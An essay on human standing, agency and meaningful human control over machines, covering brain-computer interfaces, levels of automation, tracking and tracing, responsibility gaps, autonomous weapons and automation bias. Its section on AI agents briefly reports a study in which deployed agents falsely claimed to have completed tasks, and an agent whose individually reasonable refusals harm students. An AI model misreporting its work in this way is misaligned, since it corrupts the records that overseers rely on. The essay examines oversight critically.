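# Human standing and agency in human-machine systems: automation, brain-computer interfaces and meaningful human control

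## What human standing, agency and control mean

A human-machine system is a set of people and machines that together produce a decision or an action. Examples include a pilot with an autopilot, a welfare office whose software sorts claims, and a person with paralysis who moves a cursor through electrodes in the brain. In each case a machine determines part of what happens, and philosophers, lawyers, engineers and neuroscientists disagree about how that affects the people involved. Some hold that each step of integration takes away some of a person's command over their own life, while others hold that it can restore command lost to illness or complexity. Both sides use the words "standing", "agency" and "control", but they do not always mean the same things by them.

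Brad Smith's case shows why the meanings of "agency" and "control" matter. Smith has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and he can no longer speak. A brain implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink lets him move a computer cursor. In Fox News' *Brain implant enables ALS patient to communicate using AI*, he describes a chat app that picks up the conversation around him and offers replies written by a language model, software that generates text by predicting likely words. He picks a reply, and an AI copy of his old voice speaks it. When a friend asked him for gift ideas for a girlfriend who loves horses, Smith chose one of the app's suggestions, a bouquet of carrots. According to Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan*, Smith admitted that the ideas do not always come directly from him.

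The obvious answer to who said the line is Smith, and that is mostly right. Nothing would have come out of the loudspeaker without his choice, and a friend who disliked the idea would have complained to him. But he did not think of the line or word it. Whether that matters depends on whether we are asking who caused the words, who controlled them, whose reasons they expressed, or who has to answer for them.

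Speed is also a reason to accept the help. People with late ALS can often type only with eye movements, and *Using large language models to accelerate communication* reports that such typing is usually under 10 words a minute, compared with up to 190 for spoken English. A joke typed that slowly arrives after the conversation has moved on. Smith calls his app imperfect but says it keeps him in the conversation.

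A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns recorded brain activity into commands. Electrodes on the scalp or inside the skull pick up electrical signals from nerve cells, and software called a decoder infers from them what the user is trying to do. Engineers train the decoder by having the user attempt known movements or words and matching the recordings to them. Its output drives a cursor, a robotic arm or a speech synthesiser, and the user watches the result and adjusts. Smith's implant has over 1,000 electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement, and he steers by thinking about moving his tongue and jaw, according to *The first nonverbal patient to receive Elon Musk's Neuralink shares a video*. Other BCIs decode attempted speech into text or, as *Stage-Based Communication Rehabilitation in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS)* reports, straight into a voice that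 keeps features such as tone and speed. Some add a language model, which *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* compares to autocorrect. Some devices send current into the brain, as deep brain stimulation does to relieve the tremor of Parkinson's disease. Closed-loop stimulators adjust that current automatically in response to the brain activity they record.

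### Three senses of human standing

"Human standing" has no settled definition, but it roughly means a person's position as someone who counts morally, can make claims on others and has a say in decisions. A machine can affect one of these without affecting the others. The closest legal concept is dignity, and *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (Waldron, 2009) finds no canonical definition of that in the law either, citing a jurist's remark that its meaning has been a matter of intuition.

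To count morally, or to have moral status, is to matter for one's own sake. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo, 2026) connects moral status with Kant's rule that one must treat a person as an end and never merely as a means. The German Constitutional Court applied this idea in 2006, when it held that a statute allowing the air force to shoot down hijacked airliners violated the constitution's guarantee of human dignity. The court reasoned that the passengers had the same protection even if they had only minutes to live.

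It is harder to say what gives a person this status. Locke pointed to self-reflection and memory, and Kant to rational self-legislation, but any such test raises a worry about people who fail it. Pope John Paul II attacked the equation of personal dignity with the capacity for explicit communication, a complaint that bears directly on people who cannot speak because of paralysis. Waldron thinks the complaint is a little overstated but accepts that the cases of infants and profoundly disabled people need an answer. His answer, taken from Locke, is that children are born to a rank they do not yet exercise, like heirs to a title. This works better for infants than for people who will never acquire the relevant capacities. Smith's case does not need this argument, because he lost only speech and movement.

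Human standing can also mean the authority to make claims on others. Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, gives the example of a man standing on someone's foot. The man may see the victim grimace, think the pain is bad and move. That reason would apply to anyone who could end the pain, and the victim need not address him. If the victim instead says "Get off my foot", the demand gives the man a reason that exists only because the victim has the authority to make it, and he is answerable if he ignores it. Darwall calls reasons of this kind second-personal. He also imagines a person who carefully avoids other people's feet, and may even treat the rule as supreme, but denies that anyone is entitled to hold him to it. Although this person follows the rule faultlessly, he fails to respect others as persons because he does not recognise their claims on him.

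Darwall defines authority, valid claims, responsibility to someone and second-personal reasons in terms of one another, and he argues that no premise free of these notions can entail a conclusion that contains them. So showing that the world goes better when people can complain does not establish that they have the authority to do so; one must already accept that they have it. Darwall concedes that a sceptic could accept every definition and still doubt that such reasons exist. However, his analysis does identify a wrong that a count of harms would miss. An office whose software always paid the right benefit, but which heard no complaints, would resemble the man who never treads on feet.

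Equal civic rank is a person's place in society relative to everyone else. Waldron hypothesizes that societies kept the old aristocratic sense of dignity but raised everyone towards that rank, so that everyone can now expect some of the respect once given to nobles. He borrows the philosopher Gregory Vlastos's picture of a society with a single, very high caste. On this account, rank differs from worth because people defer to the holder of a rank, whereas they protect or treasure a thing of value. Waldron admits that some privileges look smaller once everybody has them, such as a nobleman's right to a voice in affairs of state, which becomes one vote among tens of millions.

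Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, approaches equal rank through egalitarian politics. She criticizes philosophers who took equality to mean compensation for undeserved bad luck, and argues that egalitarian movements wanted to end oppression and build a community whose members stand in relations of equality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this relational equality, in contrast to distributive equality, which demands equal shares of some good. For Anderson, people who stand as equals in discussion are entitled to take part without groveling for a hearing, and others are obliged to listen and respond. She would let people exclude someone for demonstrated communicative incompetence, but only if that person has a reasonable chance to regain their place. That condition matters a great deal for a person who types at ten words a minute, because people who will not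 wait treat slowness as if it were incompetence.

A person can easily keep one of these and lose another. Take a paralysed hospital patient who cannot speak. The nurses watch his face and relieve his pain, so they plainly treat him as someone who counts. But if nobody gives him a way to refuse a treatment, they can respond to his pain but not to his will. With a letter board he can make demands again, and the staff have to answer them. After he goes home, he may be able to sue a driver who injures him but not enter the town library, because it has only stairs. Anderson regards exclusion from such places as second-class citizenship, even for people who hold every political right.

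Waldron distinguishes having a status from having others respect it. A free man kept in chains by mistake is still legally a free man. Similarly, the patient without a letter board still has the authority to refuse, but he has lost any means of using it and anyone who acknowledges it.

### Agency and autonomy

Agency is the capacity to act for reasons and to affect the world by doing so. Some definitions also include other conditions, such as informed choice and meaningful control in *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026). That may suit a discussion of schools, but it settles by definition whether a person who acts on purpose through a machine also controls the result, which should remain an open question. Moral status does not depend on agency. Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo give the example of a brain in a vat, which could be a person without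 being able to do anything. A BCI can restore a paralysed person's agency, but that person already had moral status.

The sense of agency is the feeling or judgement that one caused an action. People can have it for actions they did not cause and lack it for actions they did. Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo report that it tends to fall when people see an AI system as more of an agent, even if their actual control stays the same. A user's statement "I did that" is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the user caused the action.

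Autonomy, in a person, means governing one's life by reasons and values that one can endorse as one's own, though what makes them one's own is disputed. Engineers who call a machine autonomous mean only that it runs without human input. Personal autonomy also differs from free will. Cavalli, in *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, treats free will as mainly a metaphysical question about causation, and autonomy as a normative idea about acting on reasons that are one's own.

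Harry Frankfurt's answer was based on the structure of the will. People have desires about their own desires. An addict who wants the drug but wishes the craving would not win is at odds with the desire that moves him, while an addict who is content to want it is not. Gerald Dworkin stressed that an autonomous person can reflect on her motives and either accept them or try to change them in light of her values. On accounts like these, a borrowed line can be Smith's own, because he considered the idea about the carrots, found it creative and funny, and endorsed it.

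The standard difficulty is that what a person endorses may have helped produce the endorsement. If months of the app's suggestions had shaped Smith's taste in jokes, his approval of a new suggestion would be partly a result of the earlier ones. Asking whether he also approves of his taste raises the same problem, because the app could have shaped that approval too.

Relational theorists hold that other people and surroundings help to make a person autonomous, and can also destroy that autonomy. Feminist critics from the 1980s on, including the psychologist Carol Gilligan, objected that the self-sufficient rational chooser was a male-coded ideal with no room for care and dependence. Michael Sandel attacked the idea of the "unencumbered self", a person supposedly complete before any social tie. Cavalli largely follows the relational view. He places autonomy on a spectrum between complete determination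 and self-determination, and argues that a person's autonomy shifts with their circumstances. He acknowledges that this could dissolve the idea of autonomous action altogether, and he wants to keep the norms that grew out of the older view, such as informed consent and personal responsibility.

The two approaches differ on dependence. On the endorsement account, the number of machines between Smith and his listeners does not matter as long as he endorses the words. A relational theorist will also ask who determines the options, whether a company could withdraw the app, and whether Smith's friends would wait while he typed a reply of his own. A contented user with few options may be autonomous on the endorsement account but much less so on the relational one.

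### Causing, controlling and supervising

Causing an outcome is also different from controlling it. A driver whose brakes fail causes a collision that she cannot control, while a driving instructor with a second brake pedal can control a whole lesson without touching the pedal. Control is the ability to make things go one way or another in line with one's aims, and a person can control some parts of an outcome but not others. Smith controlled whether the app spoke and which reply it spoke, but he could only choose among the wordings it offered. *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* describes a related division inside speech BCIs as shared control, in which predictive algorithms shape the output in ways the user cannot govern, and how much control the user loses depends on how it is split. Philosophers of responsibility also use a stricter notion, guidance control,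 which requires that the action come from the person's own responsiveness to reasons.

A common shorthand describes a person's position in supervising a machine. Suppose a bank uses software to catch fraudulent payments. If the software flags a payment but only a clerk can block it, the clerk is *in the loop*. If the software blocks payments by itself while the clerk watches and can reverse its decisions, the clerk is *on the loop*. If it blocks them and nobody can intervene, humans are *out of the loop*. The shorthand is also used in policy; *Human Agency and Oversight*, a guide for AI practitioners, links the European Commission's aim of protecting rights and dignity to keeping a "human-in-the-loop". But the shorthand describes only a person's position, so a clerk who has two seconds for each payment still counts as in the loop. Education specialists at a workshop summarised by Viberg and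 colleagues called oversight necessary but insufficient for meaningful agency, though this is their considered opinion rather than an experimental result.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens offered a finer scheme in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They divided a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. The paper uses a ten-point scale for decision selection.

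| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the human decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request |
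| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the human |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the human |

The human is in the loop up to level 5 and on the loop at level 6. From level 7 the human can at best respond after the fact, and at level 10 the human is out of the loop. Because the four functions can be automated to different degrees, a system often has no single level of automation. Smith's app takes in the conversation and produces the voice with almost no work from him, but its decision-making is near level 3, since it shows him a few replies and leaves the choice to him. A designer who wanted to make him faster could have the app speak its top-ranked reply unless he stopped it within three seconds, which would be level 6. Smith would keep up with his friends better, but some of what he said would be replies he had merely failed to stop.

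## When a machine counts as under meaningful human control

The bank clerk who has two seconds for each payment is in the loop but lacks what philosophers and lawyers call meaningful human control, which is control good enough for a person to be rightly responsible for what a machine does. According to Wood (2026), Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase when he called on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. It became a slogan in treaty talks, and researchers have since applied it to driverless cars and medicine. For several years nobody could say in detail what the phrase required.

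*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offered an account that a lot of later work builds on or disputes. It begins with the reasons why a person's presence is not enough for meaningful control. A person may be able to affect one part of a process but not the part that matters most morally. The clerk can block a payment, but she cannot change the rule that makes the software flag certain customers. A person may also have too little information or too few options, as when the job is to press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. More time would not always help. After an algorithm flagged the architect Eyal Weizman as a security threat and he lost his US visa waiver, the analyst on his case said he did not know what had triggered the flag.

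Even a well-informed person may misjudge what the machine can do, or be unable to react properly under pressure. These limits also matter in law, because criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. If a government merely names an officer as responsible for a weapon, courts may be unable to convict him fairly.

### Guidance control

Philosophers of free will had long asked what control people need over their actions to be responsible for them. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza answered that people need guidance control. A person has guidance control over an action when the process that leads to it, which Fischer and Ravizza call its mechanism, is the person's own and is moderately responsive to reasons.

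A mechanism responds to reasons if, in a wide enough range of circumstances, it would lead the person to recognise a strong reason and act on it. For example, a man with agoraphobia sees from his window that somebody in the street needs help. He accepts that he ought to go out, but his phobia makes it extremely hard. His mechanism does not respond enough to reasons, so he has an excuse for not going. The test concerns the mechanism actually at work in him. We ask how it would behave in other circumstances to find out what it is like, and he need not be able to bring those circumstances about.

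The ownership condition deals with people whose mechanism responds to reasons but came from someone else, as in brainwashing or psychological manipulation. A person makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it. To do this, she must see, on good evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that other people may have moral reactions to her as a result. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has taken responsibility in this sense, because he knows the coin is random and cannot blame it for the result.

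Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, meaning they hold that people can be responsible for actions that earlier causes fully explain. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately chose a compatibilist theory. Someone who thinks responsibility depends on a special human power to escape causation may conclude that nobody is responsible for any decision handed to a machine. A compatibilist can instead count the machine as part of the mechanism through which a person acts, and ask whether that whole mechanism responds to reasons and belongs to someone.

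### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to explain what it means for a machine to respond to reasons. Nozick wanted to explain why a true and well-justified belief can still not be knowledge. Suppose a viewer is watching a Wimbledon final in which Federer is close to beating Nadal. While the viewer is making coffee, rain stops play and the BBC shows last year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. The viewer comes back, sees Federer at match point, switches off and concludes that he is this year's champion. Play resumes later and Federer does win. The viewer's belief was true and well justified, but it was not knowledge, because he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

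For a person to know a proposition P, Nozick requires that:

1. P is true;
2. the person believes P;
3. if P were false, the person would not believe it;
4. if P were true, the person would believe it.

The viewer meets conditions 1 and 2 but not condition 3. Conditions 3 and 4 concern what would happen in situations somewhat different from the actual one. Even when P is true and the person believes it, condition 4 further requires that the person would still believe P if circumstances changed in ways that left P true.

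A machine can succeed at its task without tracking. Suppose an image classifier is trained on labelled photographs to tell wolves from huskies. If all the wolves stand on snow and none of the huskies do, the classifier can get every answer right by detecting snow.

| Photograph | Like the training photographs? | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | Yes | Wolf |
| Husky on grass | Yes | Husky |
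| Husky on snow | No | Wolf |
| Wolf on grass | No | Husky |

The classifier tracks snow rather than wolves, but a tester who used only photographs like those in the training set would find no errors. It labels a husky on snow as a wolf, which violates condition 3, and it fails to detect a wolf on grass, which violates condition 4.

Meaningful human control requires a machine to track human reasons as well as facts, meaning that it would behave differently if the morally relevant reasons or the relevant facts were different. If an officer will not attack a target when children are there, her weapon system has to detect whether children are present and hold fire because they are. If her reasons changed, its behaviour would have to change too. Software that works with probabilities can meet this condition, but somebody has to decide how reliable it must be. Designers can also make tracking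 easier by simplifying the machine's surroundings. For example, a driverless car that copes badly with cyclists may track well enough on a road where they have separate lanes.

### Tracing

Tracing corresponds to ownership. A drunk driver who hits somebody may be unable to control the car at that moment, but his responsibility traces back to when he chose to drink, knowing he would drive. If somebody had secretly drugged his tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead. With complex machines, it usually traces back to several people. Pilots defer to a collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency, so a pilot ought to check beforehand that the cockpit will let her do what she should. But she cannot inspect everything herself, so the designers should give her a system she can check.

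Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold those effects against her. Suppose the programmers know exactly how limited a weapon is but assume that the commanders will answer for it, while the commanders accept that they will answer for it but overestimate what it can do. None of them meets both requirements, even though they mean no harm.

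A system can meet the tracking and tracing conditions and still be used to do wrong, because meaningful human control determines only whether someone can answer for what the system does. For example, a commander might knowingly choose a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war and use it for an unlawful attack. The weapon would respond to her bad reasons, and she would clearly be guilty.

### The responsibility gap

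The case of the programmers and commanders is an example of a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no human can fairly be held responsible for it. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004, arguing that when a machine keeps learning from experience, neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do, so it would be unfair to blame them for it. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. As Veluwenkamp (2022) summarises it, Sparrow considered whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself could be held responsible, and found none of these options satisfactory. The laws of war require that somebody can justly be held responsible for the deaths, so Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

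Not everyone accepts this. Johannes Himmelreich (2019) disputes the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm, and argues that command alone can make them responsible. Peter Königs (2022) grants that responsibility gaps may exist but doubts that anyone has shown why they would be a serious problem. John Danaher (2022) goes further and welcomes some of them. People sometimes face tragic choices in which every option wrongs somebody, and he thinks handing a few of these choices to machines could spare people a heavy moral burden.

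Danaher's argument is easier to accept on behalf of the person who would have had to choose than on behalf of the person who lost out. If software decided which of two patients got the last ventilator, the other patient's family might have a complaint but nobody to address it to. That is a loss of standing in Darwall's sense, and money does not fully repair it. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin propose treating the drivers of self-driving cars as collectively responsible, which could justify a compulsory tax or insurance. Such a fund could pay a victim, but she would not get an explanation of why the car hit her from it.

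Veluwenkamp separates two questions that the debate often confuses: whether anyone is responsible for a harm, and whether we can find out who. In a company with hundreds of engineers, someone could be responsible even though nobody can identify them. He also points out that control would matter even if Himmelreich and other sceptics were right that there are no responsibility gaps, because we would still want the right person to have it.

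### Which reasons the machine should track

"Reasons" is a broad term, so engineers need to know which ones to build for. In 2020, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed arranging reasons on a scale from proximal to distal. When a car steers right, the proximal reason may be the driver's intention to leave the motorway. More distal reasons may include her plan to get home, her wish to go to bed early and her aim of doing well at work the next day. A car may respond perfectly to the proximal reasons, slowing and merging at the right moments, but still fail a distal one by driving as if she wanted to get home fast when she wanted to get home safely.

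Veluwenkamp also distinguishes motivating reasons, which are mental states that move someone to act, from normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of acting. The two can differ when people make mistakes. A driver may want to overtake because she believes the next lane is empty, when there is a motorcyclist in it. She has a motivating reason to pull out and a strong normative reason not to. Much of the literature describes tracking in terms of intentions and plans, and a car that tracked those would pull out. Veluwenkamp thinks this misreads the theory behind it. An addict acts on motivating reasons, since he wants the drug and believes it will give him a high, but he cannot act on his normative reasons to stop. If people have control because they can respond to normative reasons, then machines should track normative reasons too.

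This creates a difficulty that Veluwenkamp himself raises. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, all normative reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that if preventing suffering is a reason for one person to do something, it is a reason for everybody. The operator and the designer of a car would then have the same reasons, and we could not work out which of them is responsible from the fact that the car tracks those reasons. One could reject such theories, or go back to motivating reasons and give up the support of Fischer and Ravizza. Veluwenkamp prefers to use tracing alone to determine who is responsible, and tracking only to determine how the machine should behave. That seems to be the option that gives up the least, since tracing was always the condition that picked out a person.

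Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023) looked for something more concrete and named four properties that designers can aim for:

- People have specified the morally loaded situations in which the system ought to operate.
- The humans and the machine have suitable and compatible representations of each other and of the task.
- Each person's responsibility matches her ability and authority to control the system.
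- Explicit links connect what the machine does to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The bank clerk's job fails the test of matching responsibility to control. If the bank blames her for every fraud she lets through, it holds her responsible for far more than she can control in two seconds.

Lucas Suryana and colleagues (2025) applied tracking and tracing to cars already on the road. They interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, which steer, accelerate and brake while the driver must keep watching the road. Tracking fell short when the cars did not meet drivers' expectations of safety, for instance in bad weather or where road infrastructure was poor. Tracing varied with how consistently drivers followed the safety rules, how confident they felt and which of the two systems they were using. Interviews suit tracing fairly well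 because it depends on what people understand about the machine and their own position, but they are weaker evidence on tracking. A driver can report when the car surprised him, but he would have nothing to report if it braked at the right moment for the wrong reason, like the classifier that looked for snow.

### Control over AI agents

AI agents, which plan and carry out long series of actions towards a goal, make distal reasons more important. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine the leader of a research group whose agent handles her correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she had to approve every message, there would be little point in having the agent. Over a week, the agent declines several meetings, each for a decent reason, such as a taken slot or a peripheral topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, so the refusals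 fall mainly on them. The leader is committed to mentoring and would reject this pattern if she saw it, although she might have approved each refusal individually.

Baum and colleagues propose that a person control an agent mostly before it acts, through a "normative agenda". The agenda sets out the agent's purposes, the limits on what it may do, the values it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and the conditions under which it must hand a case back to her. After each period of work, she inspects the record of its actions and revises the agenda. For this to work, the agenda must preserve how reasons can outweigh one another, a busy person must be able to read the record, and her revisions must take effect promptly.

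Baum and colleagues also use the agenda to reply to Veluwenkamp. The leader's reasons come from her roles as supervisor of these students and member of this institution, so they are hers even if the moral principles behind them apply to everyone. Baum and colleagues accept that this reply covers only cases where somebody has such a role. When harm occurs, they hold the leader to strict moral answerability, which means she must explain and justify the agenda whether or not she was at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. Being answerable in this sense does not settle whether she also deserves blame.

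This argument concerns what oversight should be, and nobody has yet shown that such oversight works in practice. Baum and colleagues cite a live study in which testers provoked deployed agents into eleven kinds of failure. Some agents reported completing tasks they had not completed, and false reports like these would corrupt the record the leader has to inspect. Baum and colleagues accept that if agents cannot meet the requirements, people should delay using them for high-risk work rather than weaken the requirements. Inspection also comes too late for the students the agent has already turned away.

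### One phrase, several demands

Some critics think "meaningful human control" covers too many different demands. "Meaningful" might describe the human, so that only someone with medical training could control software that reads X-rays. It might instead describe the control, or refer to the things that matter in life, such as which films deserve to be made. The human could be the designer, the operator, a government, or a person affected by the machine. A cyclist who usually makes eye contact with drivers before she crosses loses some control when the car drives itself, however well its owner controls it. These critics also think tracking in effect requires human-like behaviour, so a machine good enough at moral reasoning could satisfy it with no human involved in the decision.

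Tracking by itself is open to that complaint. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require tracing, which no machine can satisfy alone because it depends on a person who understands the system and knows they are responsible for it. Both writers also say that designers must first establish whose reasons count in a given setting. The cyclist is a harder case for their account. Her reasons can count, and a well-designed car will brake for her, but neither condition gives her an active role.

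A related criticism is that people want human control for different purposes, and that each purpose requires a different arrangement. For safety, the human should be wherever tests show that she prevents the most harm, which may be far from the decision to fire in a missile-defence system that has to react at once. For dignity, on most accounts, a human must take the last step before a killing. For consent, the people affected need to understand the system well enough to challenge it. Other purposes include knowing whom to hold responsible and keeping the public's trust. A back-up driver in a self-driving car might help keep that trust even if she made the car no safer.

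Tracking and tracing are best suited to the purpose of responsibility. They also help with safety, since a person who knows she will answer for a machine has a motive to prevent accidents. They would not satisfy someone who thinks it is degrading to die by a machine's decision even when a general can answer for it. The criticism shows that the account covers less than its name suggests, but not that it is wrong about responsibility.

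### Limits set in advance

Many campaigners believe that a human must decide on each attack as it happens. Wood argues that this requirement would in effect ban autonomous weapons, and that it would also forbid existing anti-missile defences that nobody objects to. In his view, people can control a weapon by limiting it beforehand, even if they cannot recall it. He describes an anti-tank weapon that finds targets by radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it out at night when farmers are at home. She can also restrict its range, set it to switch itself off after an hour, and require matching readings from several sensors before it fires. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the policy loop, in which people set the rules, and the firing loop, in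 which the weapon carries them out. He thinks control requires people only in the policy loop.

His argument has limits, most of which he states. It assumes that the weapon's users are competent and act in good faith. It excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, and he does not offer it as a case for using autonomous weapons.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control does not require closeness in time or space. They discuss Roorda's proposal that NATO's procedures for choosing targets already provide enough control, and object mainly that a procedure cannot guarantee understanding. A commander would have to judge, among other things, whether civilians may be nearby, whether her staff could switch the weapon off and whether an enemy could take over its software. Wood's demand for competence partly answers this objection.

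They still disagree about what happens after launch. Suppose villagers bring out a bulldozer that night to dig people out of a collapsed house. Wood would compare the commander to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building the enemy is firing from. The soldier controls the grenade, even though he does not control every outcome and knows civilians may be inside. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a weapon is not under meaningful human control if it starts attacks unsupervised in a changing, unstructured place and cannot adjust to what it meets there. Limits set in advance work only as well as people can predict what will be inside them, so Wood's position is more convincing for the open sea than for a village.

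Wood also attacks tracking directly. In his example, he sets his office thermostat to 72°F and is then visited by a colleague with a medical condition that may make him ill if the room is too cold for him. The thermostat cannot respond to that reason, but Wood says it is still under his control and he has simply been forgetful. He would say the same of a smart thermostat that learned how warm he feels and cooled the room because he was wearing a thick sweater.

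Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that the system includes Wood, and that Wood and his thermostat together would have responded if he had remembered his colleague. They could add that a machine may track its user's reasons while failing to track better ones, as the unlawful commander's weapon does. The case is harder for Veluwenkamp's version, because the colleague's health is a normative reason to warm the room, and the thermostat fails if it has to track such reasons itself. Tying tracking to good reasons describes a machine's good behavior better than it describes someone's control over the machine.

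Wood suggests that a person in the loop can have less control than one who is absent. He calls a machine will-extending if someone decides what to do and uses it to do it, and will-offloading if people leave the decision to it. Software that recommends targets to an analyst cannot fire anything, but an analyst who defers to it has stopped making the choice, even though every strike needs his approval. Wood grants that good design and training can prevent this. How often people defer has to be found by experiment.

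### Control without a say

A system can meet the tracking condition while its user has no say in what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly say that the reasons a machine tracks may belong to designers, programmers or legislators, provided they are the relevant ones. This is often welcome. For example, a driverless car should obey the traffic rules set by public authorities, whatever its passenger thinks of them.

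Control by someone other than the user is less welcome in a device that speaks for the user. Suppose the company behind Brad Smith's chat app removed every rude or angry reply because its managers wanted to avoid complaints. The app would respond reliably to the managers' reasons, and an engineer who understood the filter could answer for it. Smith could still pick a reply, but not a rude or angry one.

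The managers' reasons don't seem to be the relevant ones when a man is talking to his friends, but this does not follow from the two conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people can agree on the definition of tracking and still disagree about whether a system satisfies it, because they disagree about whose reasons matter. That question has to be answered from outside the account, and the answer will vary with the task. In conversation, the speaker's reasons should count, within the limits that apply to anyone's speech. In traffic, the public's should.

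The agent also affects people who neither use nor design it. The students whose meetings it declined did not choose it and never see its agenda. Baum and colleagues want such people to be able to contest what an agent does, and they concede that this requires recognised standing and resources, which the software cannot supply. Without these, a research group could run a well-controlled agent for years and never ask students how it treats them.

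## Why human supervisors miss machine errors, and who is blamed

A supervisor can correct a machine's error only if she notices it. Bank clerks, pilots and plant operators often miss errors even when they have the authority and equipment to step in. Bainbridge gave much of the explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She pointed out that engineers automate a process because they expect a computer to control it better than a person would, and then ask a person to check that the computer is doing it properly.

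### How errors get past

People are bad at watching for rare events. In Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments of the 1940s, subjects watched a pointer move around a dial and reported its occasional double jumps. Drawing on his work, Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person can effectively watch a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. Managers sometimes make operators log the readings to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Bainbridge also thought it would be a mistake to keep operators alert by planting computer failures, because the operators would stop trusting the computer.

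Watching a machine work also gives a person a poorer picture of events than doing the work herself. An operator who runs a plant by hand remembers what he has just decided and what he expects to happen next. This knowledge takes time to build up, and Bainbridge noted that manual operators may arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Psychologists call knowing what is going on situation awareness. It can lapse within a single shift, while years of watching can also erode skill. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects awareness, using a navigation task and an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules. When the system failed, people with low awareness took longer to decide what to do. Participants lost less awareness if the system had left them more control, and the loss probably came from receiving information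 passively instead of working it out. Researchers therefore studied whether sharing tasks between person and machine could keep operators involved, as in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999).

A supervisor who has lost track may not have time to catch up. A computer can apply fixed rules faster than a person and weigh more factors, so she cannot check each decision as the computer makes it. She can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If engineers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear what standard she should use, and Bainbridge called this an impossible task. Automatic control can also hide a fault until it is too late. For example, a controller that keeps opening a valve to make up for a leak will keep the pressure normal until the valve is fully open.

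Even when supervisors have plenty of time, the machine's answer influences their own. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking, and it produces two kinds of mistake. If the bank's software passes a fraudulent payment and the clerk therefore doesn't look at it, she makes an error of omission. If the software flags a legitimate payment and she blocks it despite good evidence that it is legitimate, she makes an error of commission. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found that complacency, meaning too little monitoring of a machine, arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Experts showed both complacency and bias, and training and instructions did not prevent the bias.

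Deferring to a machine is often sensible. If the software is right 98% of the time, a clerk who always agrees with it will be right 98% of the time too, and one who relies on her own judgement may do worse.

### When a reviewer makes things worse

Suppose the software handles 1,000 payments and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer corrects 8 of those errors but also overturns 29 correct decisions.

| | Before review | After review |
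|---|---|---|
| Machine errors that remain | 20 | 12 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overturned | 0 | 29 |
| Total errors | 20 | 41 |

She has doubled the number of errors, although she overturned only about 3% of the 980 correct decisions. Correct decisions so outnumber wrong ones that overturning a small share of them adds more errors than she removes by correcting a good share of the wrong ones.

Review reduces the total number of errors only if *ce* > *f*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the share of cases the machine gets wrong, *c* is the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* is the share of correct outputs that she overturns. In the example, *ce* is 0.008 and *f*(1 − *e*) is 0.029, so her review adds errors, and she would have to overturn fewer than 8 correct decisions to reduce the total. The same reviewer, working at the same rates, would reduce errors if the machine were less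 accurate. If it got 200 of the 1,000 payments wrong, she would correct 80 errors and overturn about 24 correct decisions, which would reduce the total from 200 to about 144.

A simple count treats all errors as equal, but they rarely are. If each of the 8 corrected errors would have cost a customer her savings, and each of the 29 new ones delayed a payment by an hour, the bank should keep the reviewer. The reviewer is worth having if a corrected error matters, on average, more than about 3.6 times as much as a new one.

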